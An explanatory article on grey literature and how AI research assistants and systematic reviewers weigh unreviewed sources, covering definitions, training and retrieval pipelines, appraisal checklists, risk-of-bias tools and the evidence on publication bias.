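# Grey literature in AI training data and retrieval: how research assistants should weigh unreviewed sources

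## What is grey literature, and where do AI research assistants meet it?

Grey literature is research and analysis that governments, universities, companies and other organisations publish themselves instead of sending it to a journal or commercial publisher. Standard examples are government reports, working papers, doctoral theses and company white papers. Most of it never goes through journal peer review, in which outside specialists read a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. AI research assistants are systems that search for documents, read them and write a cited answer or report. They meet grey literature both in the text used to train the underlying language model and in the documents they fetch when somebody asks a question.

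*Searching for studies*, a guide for people who write systematic reviews (reviews that try to find and judge every study on a question), reports that about 10% of the studies in Cochrane's medical reviews come from conference abstracts and other grey sources. An assistant that ignores grey literature would miss such studies. It would also introduce bias, because published trials showed larger treatment effects than grey ones in all five comparisons that the guide cites. But accepting every grey source risks letting in fabrications, because language models now write reports too, and *Challenges in Evaluating the Quality and Credibility of AI-Generated Grey Literature* (Savić, 2025) warns that these reports can contain invented content.

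### Definitions

The usual definition of grey literature dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) reports that it covers whatever government, academia, business and industry produce, in print or electronically, as long as commercial publishers do not control it. A 2004 conference in New York clarified that publishing "is not the primary activity" of these producers. This excludes books from university presses, for example, because publishing is a press's main activity. Those books would count as grey under the 1997 wording, since university presses are not commercial.

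Neither version works well for the web. Schöpfel points out that a strict reading of the New York definition makes most web material grey. Of the 108 people who answered his survey, mainly information specialists and scientists, more than 60% still found the definition useful, but only a third thought it precise. The problem is worse for a company that trains a language model on a crawl of the web, since a national audit report and somebody's recipe page would both count as grey literature, and the term would hardly distinguish between sources.

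Schöpfel's remedy, the Prague definition of 2010, adds four conditions. An item must be a document, be protected by intellectual property law, meet a minimum standard of quality, and be something a library or repository would want to collect. The definition keeps theses and working papers but excludes rough drafts and undergraduate essays, and Schöpfel doubts that it covers raw data or software. The drawback is that the category now depends on a librarian's judgement. As Schöpfel writes, "Grey lies in the eye of the beholder". No librarian selects what a web crawler collects, so a developer who wanted to apply the Prague definition would first need an automatic substitute for that judgement.

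Savić instead defines grey literature by the absence of traditional peer review. This is closer to what worries people about grey literature, but it fits poorly with agency reports that do go through outside review. People who write systematic reviews also disagree about what counts as grey. O'Sullivan, Dawson and Higgins (2026), in *Barriers to searching for grey literature in systematic reviews*, surveyed 155 of them, about one in eight of those they contacted. Among respondents outside Cochrane, 69% counted dissertations as grey and 65% counted government reports.

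### Who checks it before release

The label "grey" says little about scrutiny, which runs from a formal examination to none.

| Kind | Who checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral thesis | Examiners who know the subject | Examiners rarely rerun the analysis |
| Technical standard | A committee drafts it; members comment and vote | Members may work for firms with a stake in the result |
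| Government report | Colleagues and senior officials, sometimes outside experts | The office may be judging its own policy |
| Trial register entry | Register staff look for gaps and obvious errors | Nobody referees the science, and results may never appear |
| Preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | Server moderators screen for topic and basic form | Methods and results |
| Company white paper | The firm's own staff, and perhaps nobody else | Almost everything, including the firm's interest in the conclusion |
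| Practitioner blog | The author; readers may comment later | Everything, unless readers object |

Schöpfel's surveys in France and Belgium found some kind of quality control on up to 60% of grey items, so "unreviewed" is often wrong. In *How comprehensive is comprehensive?*, O'Sullivan, Dawson and colleagues (2026) class theses, technical reports and regulatory documents as likely to have had scientific scrutiny, and blogs, press releases and preprints as unlikely to. Their division is roughly the same as the table's.

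White papers are harder to place. In *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) adapt a scheme from management research that ranks material by how well a reader can establish the producer's expertise and how far the outlet follows explicit, open rules about what it publishes. White papers are in the top tier with government reports. News articles, presentations and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow are in the middle tier, and blogs, emails and tweets are in the bottom tier. The high rank for white papers looks generous, because a firm may edit one heavily but seldom publishes its editing rules, and its sales department can be among the editors. Garousi and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that the content of a particular item can move it to another tier.

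### Research on AI is often grey too

Questions about AI are especially difficult for a research assistant because so much of the evidence is unreviewed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that the commenters cited. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% went to papers that were still preprints on the day of the comment. Counting each preprint once, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should rise because the recent preprints have had little time to be published. An assistant that refused preprints would therefore have excluded a good deal of work that reviewers later accepted, along with some material that deserves suspicion. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations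 were to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs. Tran and colleagues offer this comparison as a lead for further study, and the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

The main source of facts about a particular model is often its system card or model card, a company report that describes the model and the tests its developer ran. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of leading developers and checked 100 model cards for a list of expected topics. Technical topics appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. An assistant that excluded such cards would usually have no reviewed paper to use instead. R1, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark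 Paper*. The reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the preprint, and the referees' comments led DeepSeek to clarify what data it had trained on and to say more about safety.

### One report on its way into a model

Suppose a city government evaluates its free school meals and posts the results on its website as a 90-page PDF, without submitting them to a journal.

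The report can first reach a language model in pretraining, the long opening stage of training. The model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it, and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its predictions. To collect the text, developers or their suppliers run a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The crawl misses the report if no page links to it, the city's website blocks crawlers, or the crawler skips PDFs.

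Software then extracts plain text from the saved file. A PDF records where letters sit on a page but often not the order to read them in, so columns can run together and tables can collapse into strings of digits. Extraction may also lose the cover page, with the department's name and the date, leaving later stages nothing to build a label from. Grey documents are already at a disadvantage. Tran and colleagues note that data on authors' affiliations are less complete for websites and other grey literature than for research articles.

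Next, developers apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which documents enter the training corpus. A rule might remove pages that are very short or that repeat the same line. A classifier is a small model that developers train on examples of text they want and don't want. It scores each new document, and developers discard those below a cut-off. The score depends on how the text reads, not on whether the city counted its meals correctly.

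Documents that survive still do not count equally. In mixture weighting, developers sort the text into groups, such as general web pages, academic papers and code, and decide what share of the training run each group gets. If a group holds $n$ tokens and gets a share $w$ of a run of $T$ tokens, each of its documents appears $wT/n$ times on average. As an illustration with round numbers, in a run of 10 trillion tokens, a web group of 16 trillion tokens with an 80% share has an average of 0.5, so a given page has about an even chance of appearing at all. A group of papers with 100 billion tokens and a 2% share has an average of 2. The school meals report would therefore appear four times as often, on average, if it were grouped with the papers instead of the web pages.

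Developers can also label the report at this stage by putting its web address before its text, a method called metadata conditioning. Without such a marker, the model may get no sign of who wrote the report. Once training ends, the report has left only small changes in the weights, mixed with the effects of all the other training data, and there is no practical way to mark those changes as coming from grey literature.

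### The same report when somebody asks a question

The report can also reach the language model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The report is then still a document, with a title and an address, when the model reads it.

An assistant can retrieve a document only if it is in the index. A typical system cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The index can also store the issuing body, date and document type with each passage. If it doesn't, the assistant may retrieve a paragraph from page 57 of a report with no indication that the report is a city's assessment of its own programme.

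The system also computes an embedding for each question and retrieves the nearest passages, perhaps fifty of them. A slower model then reranks these by comparing each one with the question and giving it a second score, and only the top few go forward. At this stage, a designer can weight grey literature by adding a reliability prior, a number that depends on the source (usually on its type) and is fixed before anyone reads the document.

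Many systems have no such number. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2026), in *GLiSE*, built a tool specifically for finding grey literature in software engineering. A language model turns the user's topic into separate queries for GitHub, Stack Overflow and Google; the tool collects the results and looks for near-duplicates; then it compares the embedding of each result with that of the topic, and a classifier estimates how likely the result is to be relevant. The ranking follows that estimate. Trustworthiness is on the list of future work. Relevance filtering alone already loses a fair amount: on GitHub repositories, the better of the tool's two classifiers found 64% of the relevant items, and Mahmoudi and colleagues caution that even this figure is not an unbiased test, because they used it to choose the classifier. (Users can still look through the rejected results.)

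In the last stage, the language model writes the answer. It can use a retrieved passage or ignore it, and it can give a figure with or without telling the reader that it comes from a city's evaluation of its own programme. Human reviewers have a simple way to mark unreviewed sources. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a research survey, includes preprints because landmark AI papers may never go to peer review, and prints a small symbol beside each one it cites. Its selection was also strict, with 3 of the 78 preprints found in the search reaching the analysis.

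### Source, document and claim

"Reliable" can describe a source, such as a ministry, a firm or a preprint server. It can also describe one document from that source or one claim in the document, and the three often differ in reliability.

Knowing that a paper is on arXiv, a preprint server, can tell a reader little about it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reports that in October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Ordinary research papers need no such review. So arXiv now hosts both papers that referees have approved and papers that no referee has seen, and a single score for its web address cannot distinguish them. O'Sullivan and colleagues argue more generally that human reviewers should appraise each study's methods and not infer quality from its type or venue.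 Tyndall's (2010) *AACODS checklist*, a form for appraising grey literature, likewise separates questions about a producer's authority from questions about accuracy.

A sound document can still contain a wrong or misleading claim. Tyndall's checklist attributes the Luxembourg definition to a 1999 conference in Washington, two years after the date Schöpfel gives. In a more consequential case, the line under the headline of the Scientific American article puts the cost of making DeepSeek's R1 at $300,000. The third paragraph explains that this sum, more exactly $294,000, came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model on which DeepSeek built R1. The magazine is reputable, the underlying paper passed peer review, and the article as a whole is accurate. But a retrieval system that splits articles into passages could fetch the line under the headline without the third paragraph, and a high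 score for the magazine would only make the error look better supported.

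## How do systematic reviewers judge a report that nobody has peer reviewed?

Corvane, an invented security company, posts a 14-page white paper on its website and claims that its monitoring product cuts data breaches by 40%. The company's head of research wrote the paper, which is dated, states its aim and cites guidance from a national cybersecurity agency. According to an appendix, the figure comes from a survey of 200 customers who had renewed their subscriptions. They reported 150 breaches in the year before they installed the product and 90 in the year after. No outside specialist has read the paper. A systematic reviewer studying breach prevention must decide whether to use it, and so must a research assistant that retrieves it.

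Reviewers judge each document by its methods, authorship, interests and reporting, a process they call critical appraisal. They disagree a good deal about how to do it, especially about whether the result should be a number.

### From a ranking of formats to a checklist

Medical researchers have long ranked evidence by study design, with randomised trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. In *How low can you go?* (2008), Tyndall, a medical librarian at Flinders University in Australia, looked for an equivalent ranking of grey literature, along the lines of "conference papers yes, dissertations yes, newspapers maybe". Tyndall found none and decided that most grey literature could not be ranked by format, because respected academics also write blogs and extremists also write books. In one of the paper's examples, Stephen Hawking sketches a new theory of black holes on a dinner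 napkin for a science journalist. The format is very poor, but the sketch is still worth something because it comes from Hawking. A reliability prior based only on document type is much the same as the ranking Tyndall gave up on.

Tyndall proposed a checklist instead, which combined respect for expert opinion with the criteria that librarians already used for web pages. Two of its rules were "No author = No use" and "no date = no use". The 2010 version, *AACODS*, named after its six headings, is less strict about dates. A missing date is a strong concern, but a reviewer can try to work out when the document appeared.

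| Heading | What the reviewer asks | Corvane's white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the author have qualifications, experience, earlier work and recognition in the field? Is the organisation reputable? Is there a detailed reference list? | Mostly yes |
| Accuracy | Are there a stated aim and method, and did the author keep to them? Has anyone peer reviewed or edited the item? Do credible sources support it? Is the data collection explicit and appropriate? Does it fit with other work or offer a valid counterweight? Does a summary represent its original fairly? | Aim and method stated; no outside review; data collection explicit but poor |
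| Coverage | Does the author state the limits, such as the population studied? | Only in the appendix |
| Objectivity | Is the author's standpoint clear? Is the presentation balanced? | Standpoint clear, presentation one-sided |
| Date | Is there a date that relates to the content? Does the bibliography include key work of the time? | Dated; no independent studies cited |
| Significance | Does the item add context or something unique? Does it strengthen or refute a position? Would the research be poorer without it? Has it influenced anyone? | Yes, since few firms release breach counts |

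The reviewer answers each question with yes, no or a question mark, and there is no total score. For Corvane's paper, this gives a profile (strong on authority, weak on data collection and balance) but no rule for deciding what matters most, so two careful reviewers could decide differently. The checklist is meant mainly for grey material that is not a standard study. For an unpublished trial, reviewers should use the same tools as for a published one.

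### Scores and cut-offs in software engineering

Garousi and colleagues wrote more mechanical guidelines for software engineers doing multivocal reviews, which combine research papers with grey literature. They start with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the formal literature has too little evidence, and a single yes suggests that the review needs grey literature. They admit that almost any software topic would get a yes to the question about whether context matters, so the test rarely keeps grey literature out. They also advise reviewers to apply quick criteria first, such as the date or the number of links from other websites, because reading for content takes much longer.

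Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Software Architecture*, extended the Garousi criteria into a form with 15 questions. Each answer earns 1 or 0, and many questions also allow 0.5. Two authors score every document, and a third helps when they disagree. If $x_i$ is the score on question $i$, the document's overall score is the plain average:

$$s = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} x_i$$

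The team planned to reject grey sources with $s$ below 0.5, but it removed none. Five sources remained after full reading, a search through references and citations added four, and all nine are in the final review. Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, applied the same cut-off to 39 grey sources and removed two. Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Degradation*, used nearly the same form as Esposito and colleagues and removed one of 19 sources at this step. Across the three reviews, scoring removed 3 of 67 documents.

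One possible explanation is that earlier steps had already removed the bad material. Ahmad and colleagues began with 850 grey items and discarded 831 before scoring any, mostly for irrelevance, but their screening rules also excluded anonymous sources and pure promotion. Another is that a score of 0.5 may be easy to reach. Blog posts get a zero for outlet type, yet 18 of the 39 sources that Rasheed and colleagues scored were blog posts, and at least 16 of those must have passed. We can't tell from the counts which explanation matters more. The three reviews also aren't independent, since two of them share four authors.

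Scoring Corvane's paper gives some idea of how easy the cut-off is to meet. The questions below come from Esposito and colleagues, slightly shortened. The last column is a rough judgement of whether software could answer each question from the page itself or a simple search.

| Question | Score | Reason | Could software read it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the publisher reputable? | 1 | Well-known firm | Partly: it can measure fame |
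| Is the author at a reputable organisation? | 1 | The same firm | Partly |
| Has the author published other work in the field? | 1 | Four earlier papers | Yes |
| Does the author have expertise? | 1 | Relevant job title | Yes |
| Is there a clear aim? | 1 | Stated on page 1 | Yes |
| Do authoritative references support it? | 1 | Agency guidance | Partly: relevance is harder |
| Does it cover a specific question? | 1 | Does the product cut breaches? | Partly |
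| Is the presentation balanced? | 0 | No failures, no rival products | No |
| Is it objective rather than opinion? | 0.5 | A count, with sales talk around it | No |
| Is it free of vested interest? | 0 | Corvane sells the product | Yes |
| Do the data support the conclusions? | 0 | No comparison group | No |
| Is there a clear date? | 1 | On the cover | Yes |
| Does it discuss key related sources? | 0 | No independent studies | No |
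| Does it add something new? | 1 | Customers' breach counts | No |
| How much control does the outlet have? | 1 | White papers are in the top tier | Yes |

The points add up to 10.5, so $s = 0.70$ and the paper passes easily. It would still pass, with 0.63, if the reviewer treated a white paper like a blog post and gave it no points for its outlet. The firm's reputation counts twice, once for the publisher and once for the author. A paper whose data do not support its conclusion loses only one of the 15 possible points for that failure, though it should worry a reader most.

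Software could answer six of the questions, and Corvane gets five of the six points available on them. It gets 1.5 points on the five questions that clearly need judgement. Among the six easier questions, it does badly only on vested interest, which a program could often detect by checking whether the publisher sells the product that the document praises. A language model can attempt the judgement questions too, but somebody would have to measure how often it gets them right.

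### Judging the study behind the document

Reviewers appraising an individual study start with its method and largely ignore who published it. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, has the best-developed version of this approach. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, distinguishes a study's quality from its risk of bias, meaning the risk that its results are systematically too high or too low. A team can work to the highest standard and still produce a biased result, for instance when patients can't be kept from knowing which treatment they are getting. Ethical approval is a mark of good research but has little direct bearing on whether the result is right.

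The 2017 tool covers seven features of a randomised trial. Reviewers look at how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next allocation, whether patients and staff knew who got which treatment, and whether the people measuring outcomes knew. They also look at missing data, selective reporting and any other source of bias. At least two people independently rate each feature as "low risk", "high risk" or "unclear risk" and write down why.

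Some of these features are there because researchers have measured the damage they do. The method is to take many meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several studies), split the trials in each according to one feature, and compare the results. For concealment of the next allocation, the comparison is a ratio of odds ratios:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{poorly concealed}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{well concealed}}}$$

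An odds ratio (OR) below 1 means that the treatment reduces the odds of a bad outcome. If poorly concealed trials have an OR of 0.60 and well-concealed ones 0.75, the ratio of the two is 0.8, so poor concealment is associated with a larger apparent benefit. An early study comparing pregnancy and childbirth trials found exaggerated effects where concealment was inadequate or unclear. We would need similar evidence to know how much weight to give a question such as "has the author published more than three other works?"

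Corvane didn't run a randomised trial, so the seven-feature tool doesn't fit, but similar reasoning reveals several problems. Firms often buy a security product after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Suppose breaches at similar firms without the product fell from 150 to 100 over the same period. The fair comparison is then between 90 and 100, a reduction of 10%. The survey also leaves out customers who cancelled, perhaps because they had suffered a breach. Those who stayed counted their own breaches and knew they had bought a product to prevent them, which could have biased their counts. The product may still work, but the 40% figure is not a usable estimate of how well.

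Guideline panels and Cochrane reviewers use GRADE to rate their certainty in all the evidence on one outcome, taken together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Users then lower the rating if the studies have serious risk of bias, disagree with each other, address a somewhat different question, are too small to be precise, or look like a selection of the favourable results. Guyatt notes in *How to rate Risk of bias in Randomized controlled trials* that flaws in design or conduct can make either kind of study misleading. If Corvane's survey were the only evidence on its product, the rating would be very low, though a reviewer could still report the 40% alongside that rating.

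Reviewers assess conflicts of interest separately. Cochrane encourages its reviewers to consider whether a trial raises "notable concern about conflicts of interest" and, if so, to check whether such trials give different results from the rest. On the 15-question form, a report loses one point for a strong commercial interest, the same amount it gains for a clear date on the cover.

### When the study may not be real

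Trials do not always happen as described, but people who use a risk-of-bias tool normally assume that they do. According to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, reviews of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19 included trials that were not authentic, and later high-quality trials suggested little or no benefit. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that identified 847 systematic reviews whose meta-analyses included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%.

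INSPECT-SR is a tool for finding such trials. Its developers collected 76 possible checks, surveyed experts and likely users about a refined list, and kept 21 after a series of meetings. Before choosing the 21, they applied 72 candidate checks to trials in 50 Cochrane reviews, as described in *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025). The final list, in which a "yes" to any check signals a possible problem, has three checks on retractions and similar notices, five on conduct, governance and transparency, two on text and figures, and eleven on the results themselves.

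The reviewer uses these answers to rate each of the four groups as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". No set number of yeses leads to a given judgement. The overall rating is not an average and should normally be at least as severe as the worst group's. A retraction is usually enough by itself to decide the verdict, however good everything else looks, and since the reviewer checks for one first, they can stop there. Reviewers should exclude trials with serious concerns. They should run the analysis with and without trials that have some concerns to see whether the result changes.

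Forty people who tested a draft of the tool took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, one person would need about 37 hours to check fifty trials, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend two independent reviewers. The tool also covers only randomised trials and leaves out conflicts of interest, so it would be no use on Corvane's paper.

### Why Cochrane discourages a single quality score

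By the mid-1990s, researchers had 25 scales and nine checklists for judging trials, with between 3 and 57 items each. Higgins and colleagues tell Cochrane reviewers not to judge a trial by adding up points on a scale, and their objections apply equally to Corvane's 0.70.

One objection to adding up points is that any choice of weights, including equal weights, is hard to justify. Suppose a reviewer gives the question about supporting data, on which Corvane scored zero, a weight of $w$ and leaves the other fourteen at 1. Corvane's average becomes $10.5/(14+w)$, which falls below 0.5 only when $w$ is greater than 7. There is no evidence that the right weight is 8, 3 or 1. The score also depends on which questions are on the list. Rasheed and colleagues used a shorter form with 12 questions, and on a straightforward reading of it Corvane gets 9 out of 12, or 0.75.

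Two documents can also get the same total for different reasons. A security engineer at an obscure college might install the product in half the departments, chosen at random, compare breaches fairly, and post the results on a personal blog. On the 15-question form, the post would get full marks for objectivity, date, related sources and novelty. It would get nothing for publisher, affiliation, earlier publications or outlet, and half a point for references to little-known sources. With full marks on the remaining three questions, it would have 10.5 points, or 0.70, the same score as the Corvane sales document. A reader who saw only the scores could not tell which document reported a fair test.

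Reviewers also need to distinguish what researchers did from what they wrote down. On many scales, a trial report scores points for stating how patients were allocated, whether or not the method was any good. Higgins and colleagues single out the widely used Jadad scale, which gives heavy weight to reporting and omits concealment of allocation. Asking the researchers does not necessarily help. In a survey of 104 people who had run trials described as double-blind, 43% answered that their data analysts had not known which patients got which treatment, but only 3% of the corresponding articles reported this. Higgins and colleagues doubt that the higher figure is true, and advise reviewers to ask open questions instead of offering a list of options. A research assistant could make a similar mistake by giving credit for a methods section, such as Corvane's, just because it exists.

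Reviewers have not all followed this advice. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) examined the instructions of 50 groups and found that 41 recommended judging components separately and nine recommended a scale. All 41 told reviewers to assess concealment of allocation, but only two of the nine did. More recently, *Systematic Review of Group-Based Emotion Regulation Interventions for Autistic Children's Socio-Emotional Competence* added up checklist items and called a study low risk if it scored at least 8 out of 9, or 10 out of 13 for randomised trials. Three of the eight studies in the low-risk range had no comparison group, the same fault as Corvane's. By contrast, *Effects of propofol- or sevoflurane-containing anaesthesia on auditory brainstem responses in children* rejected totals and let one major problem outweigh any number of favourable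 ratings. For environmental scientists, the *Recommendations for applying results of critical appraisal to inform data synthesis* also rule out numeric summary scores, and suggest comparing results across studies with different risks of bias. But in a sample of 50 environmental reviews described in *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, 64% did not assess risk of bias at all.

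Reviewers can still summarise an appraisal in a single rating. INSPECT-SR ends in one of three overall ratings, and GRADE in one of four. Both avoid letting enough small strengths make up for a fatal flaw. Taking the lowest item score as the overall rating would not solve that problem, because the engineer's blog post also has zeros, for its unknown publisher and its outlet. Someone has to decide which failures are fatal for the question at hand. For a claim about cause and effect, a missing comparison group is fatal, but an unknown publisher is not.

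A reliability prior uses less information than the 15-question average, because it can use only the four questions about the publisher and author, plus outlet type. On those five questions, Corvane scores 5 out of 5 and the blog post scores 1. Relying on this score may do little harm if it only decides which document a person reads first. It does more harm if the system discards everything below a cut-off, or if a language model treats the score as the strength of the evidence. Keeping the separate answers with the document, as reviewers do, would at least let the model or the reader see why a source scored well.

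### What review organisations ask of AI developers

Since appraisal is slow, reviewers would like to automate some of it. In late 2025 Cochrane issued a joint statement with the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; JBI, a health-care research organisation in Adelaide; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE). The statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. People must oversee the AI, and the review's authors remain responsible for the result. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias assessments. A reliability score from a research assistant would seem to count as a suggested judgement.

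The statement has three requests for the developers of AI tools:

- Publish clear information about how the tool works and its terms of use.
- Publish the tests and evaluations, with a full account of the data behind them.
- Be open about strengths, limits and possible biases, including what subjects the training and test data cover. English-only data is one of the examples.

These requests come from RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations in three papers by more than 30 authors. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* says that development teams should follow open science practices, be transparent about where the tool works best and about any interests in it, keep monitoring it after release, and contribute to the wider field. RAISE also advises developers to write prompts with one set of examples and evaluate them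 with another, check whether the model's responses are stable, and test each stage of a multi-stage system separately. Automated appraisal is especially difficult to test because expert judgements to compare it with take a long time to collect and the language model may have been trained on the test material.

The statement doesn't bind companies that sell general research assistants. The four organisations have some influence over tools for their own reviewers, because a review author must justify using one and will struggle to do so if the developer has published no evaluation. Flemyng and colleagues also suggest that AI could act as a second screener in rapid reviews to reduce the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. That risk is an estimated 13% when a single person screens the abstracts, as often happens in these reviews.

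None of these documents sets a minimum standard of performance, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on one. Cochrane admits that reviewers have not even agreed how correct a review done only by humans should be.

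## What happens to conclusions when grey literature is left out?

Reading only journal articles avoids most of the slow work of appraising grey reports, but its main drawback is publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with striking or positive results are more likely to be published. Journal editors tend to favour statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, and researchers often don't submit the others.

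Suppose ten equally large studies test a reading programme. Six appear in journals, with an average effect of 0.40 on some standard scale. The other four stay unpublished and average 0.10. The average of all ten is

$$\frac{6(0.40) + 4(0.10)}{10} = 0.28$$

Someone who reads only the journals would report 0.40, which is 43% too high. All six articles could be free of errors, so appraising them carefully would not reveal the problem.

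More generally, let $u$ be the missing studies' share of the total weight, $P$ the published average and $M$ the missing average. The journals-only estimate is too high by $u(P - M)$. This error is large only if the missing studies carry a lot of weight and differ a lot from the published ones. Unpublished studies tend to be small, and meta-analysts usually give small studies less weight. If each unpublished study counted half as much as a published one, $u$ would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, the combined effect would be 0.325, and the journals-only estimate would be 23% too high.

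### How much grey trials change medical results

Medical researchers have measured this by comparing journal trials with grey trials in meta-analyses that include both. In *Does the inclusion of grey literature influence estimates of intervention effectiveness...*, McAuley and colleagues (2000) started from a random sample of 135 meta-analyses and found 33 usable publications, containing 41 separate analyses. Journal trials showed effects 15% larger than grey trials, a ratio of odds ratios of 1.15. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.04 to 1.28. For example, if journal trials of a treatment showed a 40% cut in the odds of a bad outcome (an odds ratio of 0.60), grey trials would show a cut of about 31% (an odds ratio of 0.69).

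Hopewell, McDonald and colleagues (2007), in *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions*, reviewed the five comparisons already mentioned. Published trials showed a larger effect than grey trials in all five, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. When the three comparisons with suitable data were combined, the effect was 9% larger in published trials (interval 3% to 16%).

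Ten years later, *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles...* (Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues, 2017) reviewed seven research projects covering 187 meta-analyses. It could not combine their results because the projects had measured effects in different ways. One of the seven projects was *How important are comprehensive literature searches...* (Egger, Jüni and colleagues, 2003).

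| Evidence examined | What grey or unpublished data changed |
|---|---|
| 41 meta-analyses, mixed specialities (McAuley and colleagues) | Journal trials showed effects 15% larger than grey ones |
| 60 meta-analyses, mixed specialities (Egger and colleagues) | Journal trials showed effects 7% larger; the interval included no difference |
| 11 on cancer | Benefit fell: hazard ratio 0.93 from journals, 0.96 from all trials |
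| 10 on reducing blood transfusion in surgery | Benefit grew for the one drug with figures: odds ratio 0.57 from journals, 0.50 from all trials |
| 3 on schizophrenia drugs | Estimates barely moved, but two became precise enough to be statistically significant |
| 42 on newly approved drugs | Estimates fell in 46% of cases, rose in 46% and stayed the same in 7% |
| 20 on side effects of drugs | No consistent direction; 15 estimates became more precise |

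Schmucker and colleagues concluded that leaving out grey literature exaggerates effects in only a minority of reviews. In their abstract, they count two projects in which effects were significantly larger in journals, but the second is a single speciality, obstetrics and gynaecology, within the project by Egger and colleagues. Journal trials in that speciality showed effects 34% larger than grey ones.

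In *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues (2017) looked at 129 Cochrane reviews relevant to children. The reviewers had searched for unpublished studies in 124 of them but included any in only eight. Unpublished studies made up 15 of the 780 studies overall, or 2%. When Hartling and colleagues removed them from the eight analyses, one analysis had no studies left. Among the other seven, the estimate moved by less than 5% in four and by more than 20% in three, and statistical significance did not change in any.

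### Why the answers differ

The 15% and 9% figures are gaps between journal trials and grey trials. Hartling and colleagues measured how far removing the grey trials moves the combined result. This shift is normally much smaller than the gap, because grey trials carry only part of the weight. In the data from Egger and colleagues, the gap was 7% and grey trials had 18% of the weight on average, so removing them should shift a typical result by about 1.3%, close to the actual average of 1.4%.

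McAuley and colleagues estimate that excluding grey literature inflates results by 12% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the grey trials' share of participants in their sample, which was only 11%. With so small a share, a 15% gap between published and grey trials should move a typical combined result by a percent or two. The 12% may instead describe the gap between the two groups.

But a small shift can still matter. In the cancer meta-analyses, the hazard ratio, which compares how fast bad outcomes such as deaths occur in two groups, moved from 0.93 to 0.96. That change of about 3% would be negligible on Hartling and colleagues' scale. Yet the estimated reduction in risk fell from 7% to 4%, so somebody who read only the journals would have overstated the benefit by about three quarters.

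Egger and colleagues found that 35% of cancer trials in their sample were unpublished, compared with under 10% in rheumatology and orthopaedics. In infectious diseases, grey trials showed somewhat larger benefits than journal trials, although this could be chance. Egger and colleagues counted conference abstracts and theses as unpublished, while *Searching for unpublished data for Cochrane reviews* treats both as published. This difference in definition could affect the results, since McAuley and colleagues found almost no difference between abstracts and full articles, and a larger gap between grey and published trials when they left the abstracts out.

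A more serious problem is that all these researchers could study only the grey trials that somebody had found. In the reading example, a reviewer who finds two of the four unpublished studies would report that grey literature lowered the combined effect from 0.40 to 0.325, without knowing that the full evidence gives 0.28. Hartling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviews without unpublished studies missed them or had none to find. So the small average shifts are probably better evidence of what ordinary searches recover than of the total bias.

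The reviews by Hopewell and Schmucker also shouldn't count as independent evidence. At least four of Schmucker's seven projects had come out before Hopewell and colleagues finished searching in 2005, so the two reviews probably share much of their evidence. In their discussion, Schmucker and colleagues wrongly say that Hopewell's team found larger effects in grey trials. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* reports the direction correctly. A research assistant that retrieved only the mistaken sentence would have a peer-reviewed source for the opposite of what Hopewell and colleagues found.

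### Cases in which unpublished documents changed the picture

When drug companies apply for approval, they send a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), trial results that may never reach a journal. Schmucker and colleagues cite a comparison of antidepressant trials in which the published effect was nearly one third larger than the effect calculated from FDA data. An assistant that summarised only the journal articles could give a patient too optimistic an answer, even if it cited them all accurately.

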